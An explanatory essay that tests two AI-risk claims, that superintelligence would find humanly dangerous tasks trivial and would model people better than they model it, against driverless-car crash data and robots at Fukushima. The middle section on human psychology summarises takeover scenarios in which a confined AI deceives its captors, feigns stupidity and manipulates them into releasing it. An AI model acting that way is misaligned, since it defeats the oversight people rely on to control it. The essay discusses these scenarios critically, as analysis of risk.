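# Would advanced AI find humanly dangerous tasks trivial, and would it understand people better than people understand it?

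## The two claims and the reasoning behind them

Writers on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) worry mostly about superintelligent systems, meaning those more capable than any person at nearly all mental work. The triviality claim is that such systems would regard tasks that are dangerous for humans as easy, because they would reason better, work faster and live longer. The modelling claim is that they would model human psychology better than humans model them.

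Both claims count as arguments about catastrophe because of their possible consequences. An AI that overlooks a hazard to people may expose them to it, and if that AI runs a chemical plant or a city's power supply, it may expose a great many people. In a conflict or a negotiation, the side that understands its opponent better can prepare for the opponent's moves and hide its own. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compares the human position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas.

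Neither claim implies catastrophe without a further premise about goals. Understanding people well can benefit them, as it does when a doctor understands patients. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, sets out the two theses Bostrom uses to supply that premise. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so great ability does not guarantee good will. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would still pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. An AI could therefore end up competing with people without being hostile to them. The claims about dangerous tasks and understanding people concern how that competition would go.

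### Easy, safe and trivial

The triviality claim conflates a task being easy for a machine, the task being safe for the machine, and the machine treating it as trivial. One can easily be true without the others, and most of the confusion about the claim comes from mistaking one for another.

A task is hazardous if failing at it, or being exposed to danger while doing it, can seriously harm someone. Its difficulty is how likely a given performer is to fail, so it varies between performers. A task can have one property without the other, as with a hard chess problem or driving on an empty motorway. Treating a task as trivial means rating it as easy or low in risk, or acting without the caution that its possible harm calls for. The phrase does not imply that a machine feels anything.

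A simple formula links difficulty to hazard:

expected harm = probability of failure × loss if failure happens

The loss always falls on somebody, and the formula's result depends on which person it is applied to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bomb-disposal technician fails on 2 bombs in 100 and dies in each failure, while a clumsier robot fails on 10 in 100. By the definition above, the task is five times as difficult for the robot. If the police have cleared the area, though, a failure destroys only the robot, so the job is much safer for people. But if a hospital patient who can't be moved is in the next room and would die in the blast, using the robot instead of the technician raises the patient's risk of death from 2 in 100 to 10 in 100.

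| Over 1,000 bombs | Technician | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 20 | 100 |
| Deaths, area cleared | 20 | 0 |
| Deaths, one patient nearby | 40 | 100 |

With the patient there, sending the robot is more dangerous than sending the technician. This is true whenever an explosion has more than one chance in four of killing a bystander. At exactly one in four, the robot's extra failures kill as many people as the technician's absence saves. Sending a machine because it has nothing to lose is therefore good advice only when failure poses little risk to other people.

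Treating the task as trivial is a separate matter. Planning software that counts only the cost of the robot, say 50,000 dollars, would calculate an expected loss of 5,000 dollars per bomb both in the cleared street and beside the patient, so it would handle the two jobs alike. It would have the probability of failure right but leave out the harm to the patient.

Greater skill does not remove the problem. A much better robot that fails once in 1,000 attempts would find the work easy by any ordinary standard, but if the bomb could kill 500 people, each attempt carries an expected 0.5 deaths, 25 times the figure for the technician in the cleared street. Airline pilots go through checklists before landings they have made thousands of times, largely for this reason. A machine that finds a task easy has grounds to expect success, but whether it stays careful depends on which losses it counts and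 how heavily it weighs them, and that depends more on its goals and training than on its ability.

Some tasks cause harm even when they succeed. A worker who enters a damaged reactor receives a dose of radiation whether or not the repair works, so the sum needs a separate term for that dose. When an AI plans or recommends work that a person will carry out, the relevant probability of failure is the person's. An AI that used its own success rate would send people into danger even if it had judged its own abilities correctly.

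### Speed

The figures people quote for machine speed usually come from hardware. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces Bostrom's comparison of neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with modern processors, which run at about 2 billion cycles a second. The processor's rate is ten million times higher. But a thought takes more than one firing or cycle, so a machine mind would not necessarily think ten million times faster.

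What matters is how many steps have to happen one after another. In half a second a neuron can fire at most about 100 times, so anything a person works out in half a second rests on a chain of no more than about 100 firings, with a vast number of neurons working side by side at every link. If a machine needs *k* cycles in sequence to do the work of one link, its speed advantage is ten million divided by *k*, and everything hangs on *k*. The statistician Irving John Good saw the difficulty early. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected computers to gain a million-fold advantage in pulse speed over the brain, but put the neurons of the human cortex at about five billion and concluded that a machine to rival it would probably have to be "ultraparallel" as well. Good's neuron count shows why. A single 2-gigahertz processor that spent just one cycle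 on each of five billion neurons would need two and a half seconds per link, and would think 500 times *slower* than a person. (Good did hedge: reliable components might need far fewer operations than unreliable neurons do.)

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most careful version of the estimate in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They assume enough hardware to run all the parallel work simultaneously, allow 1,000 sequential transistor operations for each neural spike, and conclude that a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a human. They present this as a bound on what is physically possible, and the calculation does not draw on any existing system. It does not cover a full simulation of a neuron, and it leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, though they would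 be surprised if that needed well over a thousand more sequential steps.

AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, notes that a computer needs a million times the computing power per second to do the same computation in a millionth of the time. More processors do not always help. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, cites Amdahl's law: if a fraction *f* of a program can run in parallel, *n* processors speed it up by a factor of 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*). With 95 per cent of the work parallel, 1,000 processors give a speed-up of about 20, and a million give hardly more. The extra processors can instead handle a larger problem in finer detail, which for a mind might amount to a bigger working memory. The forum post *Are speed superintelligences feasible for modern ML*, by a writer who disclaims any expertise, adds that processor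 clock rates have nearly stopped rising and that new computing power comes as more processors. That seems right, and it is a reason not to expect thinking speed to grow in step with computing power, although transistors are already faster than neurons.

Sotala points out that a mind 10 per cent faster than its rival gains more than a month each year, so even a modest advantage adds up. In hazardous work, faster thinking helps most clearly in emergencies, where people fail because they run out of time to think. But it does not make a valve turn faster or a fire burn more slowly, so a task whose difficulty is physical stays about as hard.

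### Better reasoning

Thinking more is a different advantage from thinking better. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge gave the standard illustration in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He called a human-equivalent mind running at high speed "weak superhumanity" and asked whether a dog's mind, run fast enough to live through a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. If it wouldn't, then some abilities can't be reached by any amount of the wrong kind of thinking, and a mind with "strong superhumanity" would surpass people roughly as people surpass dogs.

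Bostrom later divided superintelligence into three kinds, which Katja Grace summarises in *Superintelligence 5* (2014), notes for a reading group on his book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and excels at work that can be divided into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all. Bostrom thought each kind could eventually build the others, so all three may end up able to achieve the same things, even though they differ in what they can do directly.

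It is hard to give an example of a thought that no human could have, so the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer uses an analogy. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, he imagines people who serve ants and are rewarded with the satisfaction of killing anteaters. These people set up anteater farms so that they have more anteaters to kill. The ants could not have foreseen the farms, and nobody could explain the idea to them afterwards. In another scenario, a fungus destroys the colonies while the humans, who understand infectious disease, may take only actions that ants can recognise. The analogy bears on both claims, because the humans find easy what is deadly for the ants and understand what the ants want far better than the ants can understand what they want. But it assumes its conclusion by starting from the gap between ants and people, and Conitzer says the comparison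 breaks down in several ways.

Researchers disagree about whether a gap of that size is possible. Brundage quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suggested in 2015 that intelligence may run into a wall of exponentially growing complexity, which could explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite having bigger brains than ours. Fifty years earlier, Good had made the opposite suggestion about whales, remarking that with three times as many neurons as a human, some might be ultraintelligent. Whales do show that a bigger brain alone is not enough for superintelligence, but not that the wall, if there is one, is at the human level. A narrower version of the objection applies to the modelling claim, holding that people are already close to the limit of what anyone can know about people. Persuasion contests offer some evidence on this.

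### Long life

For software, "longer life" covers copying, backup and freedom from ageing, and each does something different to a hazardous task.

Sotala contrasts the two or three decades it takes to raise and train a person with a digital mind that can duplicate itself as fast as the hardware allows, so that once one copy masters a dangerous job, all of them can have that skill. A system that doesn't age or tire can also keep at a task for years and carry its experience forward, an advantage that robots in reactors and on Mars have shown in a limited form. The argument from speed also requires this durability. Vinge expected a mind that was merely sped up to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which makes sense given that one week at a million times human speed is about 19,000 years of thinking.

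If a saved copy of the AI exists, the loss term in the formula includes only the hardware and whatever the system has learned since the last save. Without a backup, an AI that could expect to run for centuries would have more to lose from an accident than any person has, and good reason to be more careful. The support for the triviality claim therefore comes from the AI being replaceable, and long life alone adds little.

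Drawing on earlier work by Carl Shulman, Sotala considers how being replaceable might affect a mind's attitudes. An "upload", a human mind transferred to a computer, might come to accept its own deletion as long as other copies survive. The worry is that it might view people's deaths the same way, though people have no copies. But a system could hold this view about itself and know that it doesn't apply to anyone else, and having backups doesn't determine which of these attitudes it would take.

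### How the argument came to include human psychology

In his paper, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he infers an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines. He argues that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition he does not examine. He says little about whether such a machine would understand people.

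Vinge considered whether people could control such a machine and thought it hopeless. He argued that it would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also doubted that it could be confined, and asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. In this thought experiment, greater speed is enough to influence the captors because the prisoners are human and already understand human-like minds.

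Yudkowsky dropped that assumption in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). In it, a humanity with an average IQ of 140 sees the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. Over decades, scientists work out that the flickers are frames of a picture from another universe, and they infer much of that universe's physics from a handful of frames. Millennia later, they realise that the aliens sending the message are trying to teach them the word for "rock", and conclude that the aliens are not very bright. Evolutionary psychologists reconstruct how the aliens could have evolved, guess at their psychology, and plan how to talk them into granting more access, while humanity pretends to be stupid. In the aliens' time, learning their psychology and persuading them to connect humanity to their internet takes thirty minutes, and the whole takeover takes three days.

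Yudkowsky's stated moral is that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently, and the story makes a decent case for this in physics. Its case in psychology is much weaker, because the laws of a universe only slightly narrow down the minds that could evolve in it, and a great many psychologies would fit what the humans in the story have seen. Yudkowsky simply stipulates that persuading the aliens is not difficult. But real AI systems are in a far better position than the story's humans, because a language model, an AI system trained to predict text, starts from an enormous quantity of human writing.

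Sotala gave a reason to expect AI to understand people better than they understand it. Other people have been perhaps the strongest selection pressure on humans, so humans probably have specialised mental machinery for understanding minds, and it leads them to treat other minds as human. Sotala cited experiments in which people kept attributing human limits to non-human minds such as God, even when explicitly told not to. Much smaller differences in mental state also cause errors. For example, calm people overestimate the self-control they will have when aroused. But Sotala thought a new AI might also start without a good model of humans, and that both sides would learn. Humans would fall behind if digital minds could modify themselves quickly, because human knowledge of them would keep going out of date. Language models have weakened the case that an AI would start with a poor model of humans,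 because they learn from human writing, but the point about rapid self-modification still stands.

Bostrom lists social manipulation as one of six "superpowers" that an AI might use to take control of the world, along with intelligence amplification, strategizing, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Grace's notes on that chapter, *Superintelligence 8* (2014), list the uses of social manipulation as escaping human control, gaining support, and encouraging people to act as the AI wants. An AI has this superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation, so out-arguing the world's best debater would not be nearly enough. The modelling claim, that an AI would understand people better than they understand it, requires much less ability.

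Several objections to Bostrom leave both claims standing. The economist Robin Hanson, for instance, doubted that one project could pull far ahead of all the others, because intelligence is a collection of many separate skills that can't all be improved in one place. His objection concerns how fast and how unevenly AI would advance, but slow, uniform progress could still produce systems that understand people very well. An objection by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, which Grace quotes, is more relevant to the claims. Bostrom had argued that a small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power. Davis replied that the much larger increases that came before humans had no such effect, and asked whether a superintelligence might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse. A system could understand people extremely well and still gain little practical advantage from it if those people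 control its off switch and refuse to talk to it.

### What "models better" means

Modelling a mind means doing one or more of three things, each of which suggests a test. The first is predicting what a person or system will do in a given situation. The second is inferring what is hidden, such as a false belief, a secret plan or a lie. The third is influence, which means knowing what would change the person's or system's behaviour, and the natural measure is how much the behaviour changes.

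Being able to predict what people do, understand what they think, or influence them does not guarantee the other two abilities. A shop can forecast next week's sales from last year's without knowing what any customer believes. An advertiser can try fifty slogans and keep the one that sells without learning why it worked. Someone can see what a friend is hiding and still be unable to talk the friend out of it. The humans in Yudkowsky's story have all three abilities, which is part of why the story is both effective and a poor guide to any particular system.

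People make two different comparisons when they say AI would understand humans "better". One is between how well AI and humans understand humans, such as whether an AI predicts a patient's choices more accurately than the patient's psychologist does. The other is between how well AI understands humans and how well humans understand AI. The two comparisons can give opposite results. Suppose that an AI correctly predicts 70 per cent of people's choices, that human experts predict 75 per cent, and that people predict 55 per cent of the AI's choices. By this measure, the AI understands people less well than the experts do, but better than people understand it.

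When applied to conflict, the modelling claim concerns the second comparison, between how well AI understands people and how well people understand AI. Most experiments make the first, between machines and human experts, which is much easier to run because both can answer the same questions about the same people. The second requires different tests for predicting people and predicting an AI, and one test may simply be harder. The two sides also have different ways of studying each other. Developers can run an AI system thousands of times from the same starting point and look at its internal computations while it works. An AI can't do that to a person, but it may have read much of what people have written about themselves.

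## Driverless cars

Road crashes kill more than a million people a year, so driving is dangerous, but it is not especially difficult. *Driving Into the Future* argues that people are on average excellent at avoiding collisions, and that researchers overlook this because nobody counts the collisions that don't happen. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate of fatal crashes since 2014 at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. At that rate, someone who drove 12,000 miles a year would average one fatal crash every six or seven thousand years. The death toll is high because people drive so many miles, and many already treat driving as trivial enough to type on a phone while doing it.

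A driverless car has to outperform human drivers, who seldom crash. Most of the evidence on whether it can comes from Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

### How the car drives

Many times a second, a driverless car senses its surroundings, predicts what other road users will do, plans a path and follows it.

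Waymo's newest cars carry 13 cameras, 4 lidars (which measure distance with laser pulses), 6 radars and microphones that pick up sirens, according to the company figures in *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*. The sensors have a range of roughly 500 metres, or 17 seconds of driving at 65 mph. Software merges their signals into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a speed.

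The software then predicts several ways each moving object might move. If a cyclist is approaching a parked van, it might estimate an 80 per cent chance that the cyclist will swing out around the van and a 20 per cent chance that the cyclist will stop (the numbers are invented). The planner compares many paths for the car and penalises those that break a traffic rule, need hard braking or pass too close to anywhere the cyclist may be. The car follows the best path for a fraction of a second, then the cycle repeats with new sensor readings. This repetition can make up for a mediocre forecast, because the next cycle corrects it, but it helps much less if the software has misunderstood the scene, since the software may repeat the same mistake many times a second.

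In unusual situations, the software can still contact a remote worker for information about the scene. Waymo says this help is part of why it can expand safely.

### Reaction time and stopping distance

Until the brakes bite, a car keeps its speed, so

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

This example assumes a car travelling at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres a second, on a dry road where hard braking slows it by 7 metres a second every second. It also assumes that a surprised but attentive person takes 1.5 seconds to notice a hazard and press the brake, while the machine takes 0.3 seconds. Both reaction times are round figures, and real drivers and cars vary.

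| Driver and speed | Distance before braking | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, 30 mph | 20 m | 13 m | 33 m |
| Machine, 30 mph | 4 m | 13 m | 17 m |
| Machine with instant reactions, 30 mph | 0 m | 13 m | 13 m |
| Person, 20 mph | 13 m | 6 m | 19 m |

If a child steps into the road 25 metres ahead, the driverless car stops with 8 metres to spare. A human driver has barely begun to brake before hitting the child at about 24 mph.

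The machine gets most of this benefit without extraordinary speed. Cutting the reaction time from 1.5 seconds to 0.3 shortens the stopping distance by 16 metres, and cutting it from 0.3 to zero saves only 4 more, because the tyres and the road determine the rest. If the child steps out 10 metres ahead, even a machine with instant reactions hits the child at about 14 mph. A mind that thought thousands of times faster than ours would gain little here. Foresight can help nearly as much as quick reactions. A person who noticed children playing by the kerb and slowed to 20 mph would stop in 19 metres.

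This example assumes that the person is paying attention. At 30 mph, a two-second glance at a phone adds 27 metres to the stopping distance, more than the machine saves by reacting faster. Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, said in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) that Waymo's cars do not get distracted or drunk, and have never run off the road into trees.

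### The crash record

Crash rates are hard to compare because driverless-car companies and human drivers report crashes differently. Until 2025, federal rules made the companies report even light scrapes, whereas about half of human drivers' crashes are never reported to the police. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the companies' reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They counted doubtful cases as reportable. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation operating, 159 met this standard, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars with no human driver. The human benchmark used police-reported crashes and official mileage from the same urban areas and years, excluding freeways because driverless Waymos did not use them then. The Waymo mileage, about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, came from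 the company.

Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. In the table below, a value of 1 means the same rate as human drivers. If an interval includes 1, chance could explain the difference.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate relative to people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Hitting the vehicle in front | 2 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
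| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

In line with the braking example, the reduction is largest where the outcome depends on the car's own attention and reactions, and much smaller where someone else has to brake. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found the same pattern across all the companies that file federal reports, using a method that doesn't need mileage. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 0.12 times as often as they were hit from behind (interval 0.05 to 0.23). For human drivers the ratio is 1. Leaving out the dominant operator barely changed the estimate but widened the interval to between 0 and 0.45.

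None of this isolates the effect of quick reactions. The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and aggressive drivers, so a machine with slow reactions would beat it too if it was never impaired and kept to the speed limit. A benchmark of alert, sober drivers would be a better test, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

Waymo's own figures are more recent and more favourable. Over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or death. The last figure implies about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. Even if that expected number is exactly right, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent because of chance.

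The human benchmark is a larger source of doubt than chance. Waymo bases it on police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to match. Without that correction, the 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent. The weighting can matter much more. In San Francisco, Waymo sets the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27 for the wider urban area. Some weighting is fair because dense streets are more dangerous than suburbs, but a fivefold gap is a good reason not to rely on any exact percentage. Even with the lower benchmark, Waymo's injury-crash rate in San Francisco was about a quarter of the human rate.

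Nearly half of the 64 Waymo crashes involved a car with nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Jang estimates that this explains about 42 per cent of the gap in how often crashes cause injury. It cannot explain why the cars crash less often, and Waymo points out that airbag deployments, which also happen in empty cars, show a similar reduction.

Deaths are still too rare to compare driverless cars with human drivers. At the human rate in the IIHS data, cars driven 50 million miles would be involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes. The Waymo cars had none, but a fleet as deadly as human drivers would also have had none about one time in three. Over 271 million miles, the expected number for human drivers rises to about six. If the Waymo cars were half as deadly, they would be expected to have about three, and human drivers would do that well or better by luck about 15 per cent of the time.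 Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to publish a separate comparison for deaths. It has reported a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

### Reading other road users

Crash counts are weaker evidence of whether the software understands people. The largest gain is at junctions, where *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study that used Waymo's mileage, found 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles (interval 87 to 99). Waymo (2025) attributes this largely to detecting and responding to vehicles that run red lights, which takes good sensors and a quick response but hardly any insight into the other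 driver's mind.

Waymo's figures through June 2026 show 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from the benchmark, and 9 with cyclists, compared with 65. The IIHS sample is too small to confirm either result. But a car can avoid pedestrians without knowing what they intend, by leaving a wide margin and braking early. Some of Jang's results look like this kind of caution. Driverless cars were standing still in 65 per cent of their sideswipes with vehicles going the same way, compared with 6 per cent for human-driven vehicles. When one vehicle turns across another's path, a driver must judge what the oncoming car will do, and crashes of this type made up less than half as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. Either good judgement or waiting for a very large gap would produce that result.

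Automated cars and human drivers have both caused crashes by misjudging each other. *Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2016 study of early test cars, examined twelve accidents. The automated car was at fault in one, because it wrongly expected another vehicle to give way. In most of the others, the human driver had expected the automated car to behave differently.

### School buses, closed lanes and police signals

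The remaining failures mostly involve rules and signals that any licensed driver is supposed to know. In Atlanta and Austin, Waymo cars drove past school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing and stop arms out. The company finished installing new software on 17 November 2025 and filed a recall the next month. A recall of this kind is a formal notice of a safety defect, and the remedy is a software update. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026), and Waymo's filing listed no collisions. On 6 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date of the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

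Waymo's cars made different errors on freeways. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes a recall the company issued after cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and three more on 9 November. Around the same time, a Waymo drove onto the shoulder to try to overtake police officers who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock.

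California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions, and suspended freeway driving everywhere. It then recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles for the closed-lane fault, and again because cars did not stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand. It had fixed the hand-signal fault by the time it filed. Its remedy so far for the closed-lane fault is to keep the cars off freeways.

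These incidents do not contradict the crash record, which covers only surface streets and leaves out dangerous acts that hurt nobody. But they do show situations where quick reactions don't help. Nobody has reported that the cars braked too late for a school bus. The difficulty is in understanding that children may cross in front of the bus, that a row of cones overrides the painted lanes, or that a police officer weaving slowly across a freeway wants everyone to stay behind. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars travel only on roads that the company has mapped in advance. If a lane closed an hour ago, the map is wrong.

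A large fleet encounters such situations far more often than a single driver does. By the end of 2025, Waymo's fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week. At that rate, the fleet would encounter a situation that arises once in a million miles, or about once in a human driver's lifetime, four times a week. School buses are common even for individual drivers. Shared software also spreads errors as efficiently as skill, so if it misreads a hand signal, every car in the fleet is liable to make the same mistake, rather than just one driver. An update can reach all the cars quickly, though the school-bus case suggests that it may not fix the fault.

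### Safer without being trivial

Waymo needed eleven years to get from its first project to a public driverless service, and seventeen years after that project began, it is still recalling its whole fleet. Uber and Cruise, a rival robotaxi company, did worse, and both shut down their programmes. Teoh and colleagues report that an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and that a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Of the companies still operating, only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate, so the good results cover only one firm's cars on certain roads. They are strong evidence that a machine can make a hazardous task much safer, but poor evidence that the task becomes easy once a machine has faster reactions.

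Nearly all the expected harm also falls on people, whether they are passengers, other drivers or pedestrians. Teoh and colleagues mention a federal investigation into a Waymo that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. The child had no say in how cautiously the car drove.

Driverless cars have driven past stopped school buses because their software did not respond correctly to the danger. A more capable driver would probably have stopped. The cars did treat a hazardous task as trivial, but the triviality claim is that machines will be careless because they are too capable to find such tasks hard.

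## Robots at Fukushima Daiichi and rovers on Mars

A driverless car's mistake may hurt people nearby, but there is hardly anyone to hurt inside a wrecked reactor or on Mars. These are also the places where a machine gains most from not needing air, food or protection from radiation. If long life makes dangerous work easy, it should do so here. Rovers have worked on Mars for years, but some of the remote-controlled robots at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant have lasted only hours.

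### The danger to a human body

After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, fuel melted in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. A gray (Gy) measures the energy that radiation deposits in a body or a machine, and a sievert (Sv) adjusts that figure for the harm to living tissue. For the gamma rays that matter most here, the two are about equal. A whole-body dose of around 4 grays kills roughly half of the people who receive it and get no treatment.

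In April 2026, workers for Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which runs the plant, pushed a fibre-optic probe into the pressure vessel that once held all of Unit 2's fuel. TEPCO's *Results of RPV internal investigation* (2026) gives a peak of about 4.7 grays an hour along the probe's path, which would deliver 4 grays in 51 minutes. TEPCO's highest 2017 estimate for the containment vessel, the larger shell around the pressure vessel, is 80 grays an hour, which would deliver the same dose in three minutes. Even where the workers stood to insert the probe, the rate was about 4 millisieverts an hour. Japan limits nuclear workers to 50 millisieverts in any one year, so nobody could spend more than about twelve hours a year there.

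Early reports gave a much higher figure for the containment vessel. Yamaguchi's *Cleaner robot pulled from Fukushima reactor due to radiation* (2017) reported 650 sieverts an hour, which TEPCO had calculated from the bright specks that radiation produces in camera images. According to TEPCO's *Internal Exploration of the Unit 2 Primary Containment Vessel (PCV)* (2017), staff testing the equipment had lowered the brightness at which a pixel counted as a speck, and nobody raised it again. Correcting this reduced the estimate to 180. TEPCO had also calibrated the method with cobalt, but most of the radiation came from caesium, which makes more specks. Correcting for caesium reduced the estimate to 80.

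### What stopped the robots

Electronics can tolerate far more radiation than people can, but cameras have been a weak point. In April 2015 TEPCO sent in two snake-like robots, each 60 centimetres long. One completed its route, but radiation had damaged its camera and TEPCO abandoned it, according to Defense One's *These Robots Are Stranded Inside a Nuclear Disaster* (2015). The robot in Yamaguchi's report was clearing a path for another machine in February 2017 when both its cameras began to fail after about two hours.

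That robot was designed to withstand 1,000 sieverts. At 650 sieverts an hour, trouble after two hours seemed roughly consistent with that limit. At the corrected rate, two hours in the worst spot would have delivered only about 160 sieverts. If radiation caused the failure, which TEPCO thought most likely, the cameras were much more fragile than the robot's rating implied. Later evidence makes this plausible. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency, reports that a camera sent no images during a 2024 operation because radiation had caused electric charge to build up on its circuit board. When researchers tested equipment by irradiating it, some of it tolerated less radiation than the manufacturer had specified.

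Debris and machinery stopped other robots. The other snake-like robot got stuck after about 10 metres. A week after the cleaning robot withdrew, TEPCO sent in a scorpion-shaped robot, but a crawler belt jammed about three metres short of the area beneath the reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *Robot surveys Fukushima Daiichi containment vessel*. TEPCO disconnected the robot's cable and left it there.

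In August 2024, poor planning delayed a robot's mission at Fukushima Daiichi by nearly three weeks. Workers were about to push the telescopic robot into Unit 2 with a set of five 1.5-metre pipes when they noticed that the pipes were in the wrong order. Contractors had laid them out in late July and nobody had checked them since, according to The Albertan's *A robot resumes mission to retrieve a piece of melted fuel*. The robot could tolerate the radiation in that room, but the workers could not rearrange the pipes before reaching their exposure limit.

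### Less than a gram in fifteen years

The telescopic robot brought out a piece of melted fuel that autumn. TEPCO had decided to proceed only if the piece gave off less than 24 millisieverts an hour at 20 centimetres. The reading was below that limit, and workers removed the piece from the robot's enclosure on 7 November 2024, according to World Nuclear News' *Fuel debris sample extracted from Fukushima Daiichi reactor*. A second attempt, on 22 April 2025, produced about 0.187 grams, according to Japan's Ministry of the Environment's *Decommissioning of Fukushima Daiichi NPS*.

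The two samples together weigh about 0.9 grams. Jiji Press' *15 Years On* (2026) reports an estimated 880 tons of debris in the three reactors, so TEPCO has removed about a billionth of it. Analysts still learned from the samples that the debris was mostly uranium and soft enough to crush, which will help engineers choose tools.

TEPCO's official target is to finish decommissioning by 2051. It expects to start large-scale debris removal in fiscal 2037 at the earliest, and its detailed plan covers only Unit 3. Even if removal started at all three reactors in April 2037, TEPCO would have to take out more than 160 kilograms every day to finish by the end of 2051. Toyoshi Fuketa, a former head of Japan's nuclear regulator who went on to oversee decommissioning at a state-backed body, has said the date looked difficult from the beginning.

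The next samples depend on a 22-metre robotic arm that has 18 axes of movement and weighs 4.6 tons. IRID (2026), the Japanese institute that developed it, had been researching ways to investigate Unit 2 since 2017 and handed the arm over in April 2026. By the end of July, the arm was stuck outside the reactor because the brake in one joint would not release. According to TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2026), engineers had recently replaced that joint's motor and tested the new one. They tried a higher voltage and shaking to release the brake, then concluded that the motor needed replacing again.

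The arm finally went in on 2 October. Its operators expect to spend about six months on the work, which includes cutting away rails and cables with water jets and mapping the interior, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026). They hope to collect several grams of debris in 2027.

TEPCO handles the arm with great care, even though nobody would die if it failed. The arm weighs 4.6 tons and has only 10 to 20 millimetres to spare in the entrance, so if it jammed there it could block the work for a long time, whereas a 5-kilogram robot could be left where it stopped because it was not in the way. TEPCO therefore rehearsed the movements on full-size mock-ups, monitors the current in the motors for early signs of trouble, and has confirmed that it can withdraw the arm even if every camera fails. As a last resort, it would cut the arm away. Using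 a machine has removed most of the danger to life, but the job is still slow and easy to get wrong.

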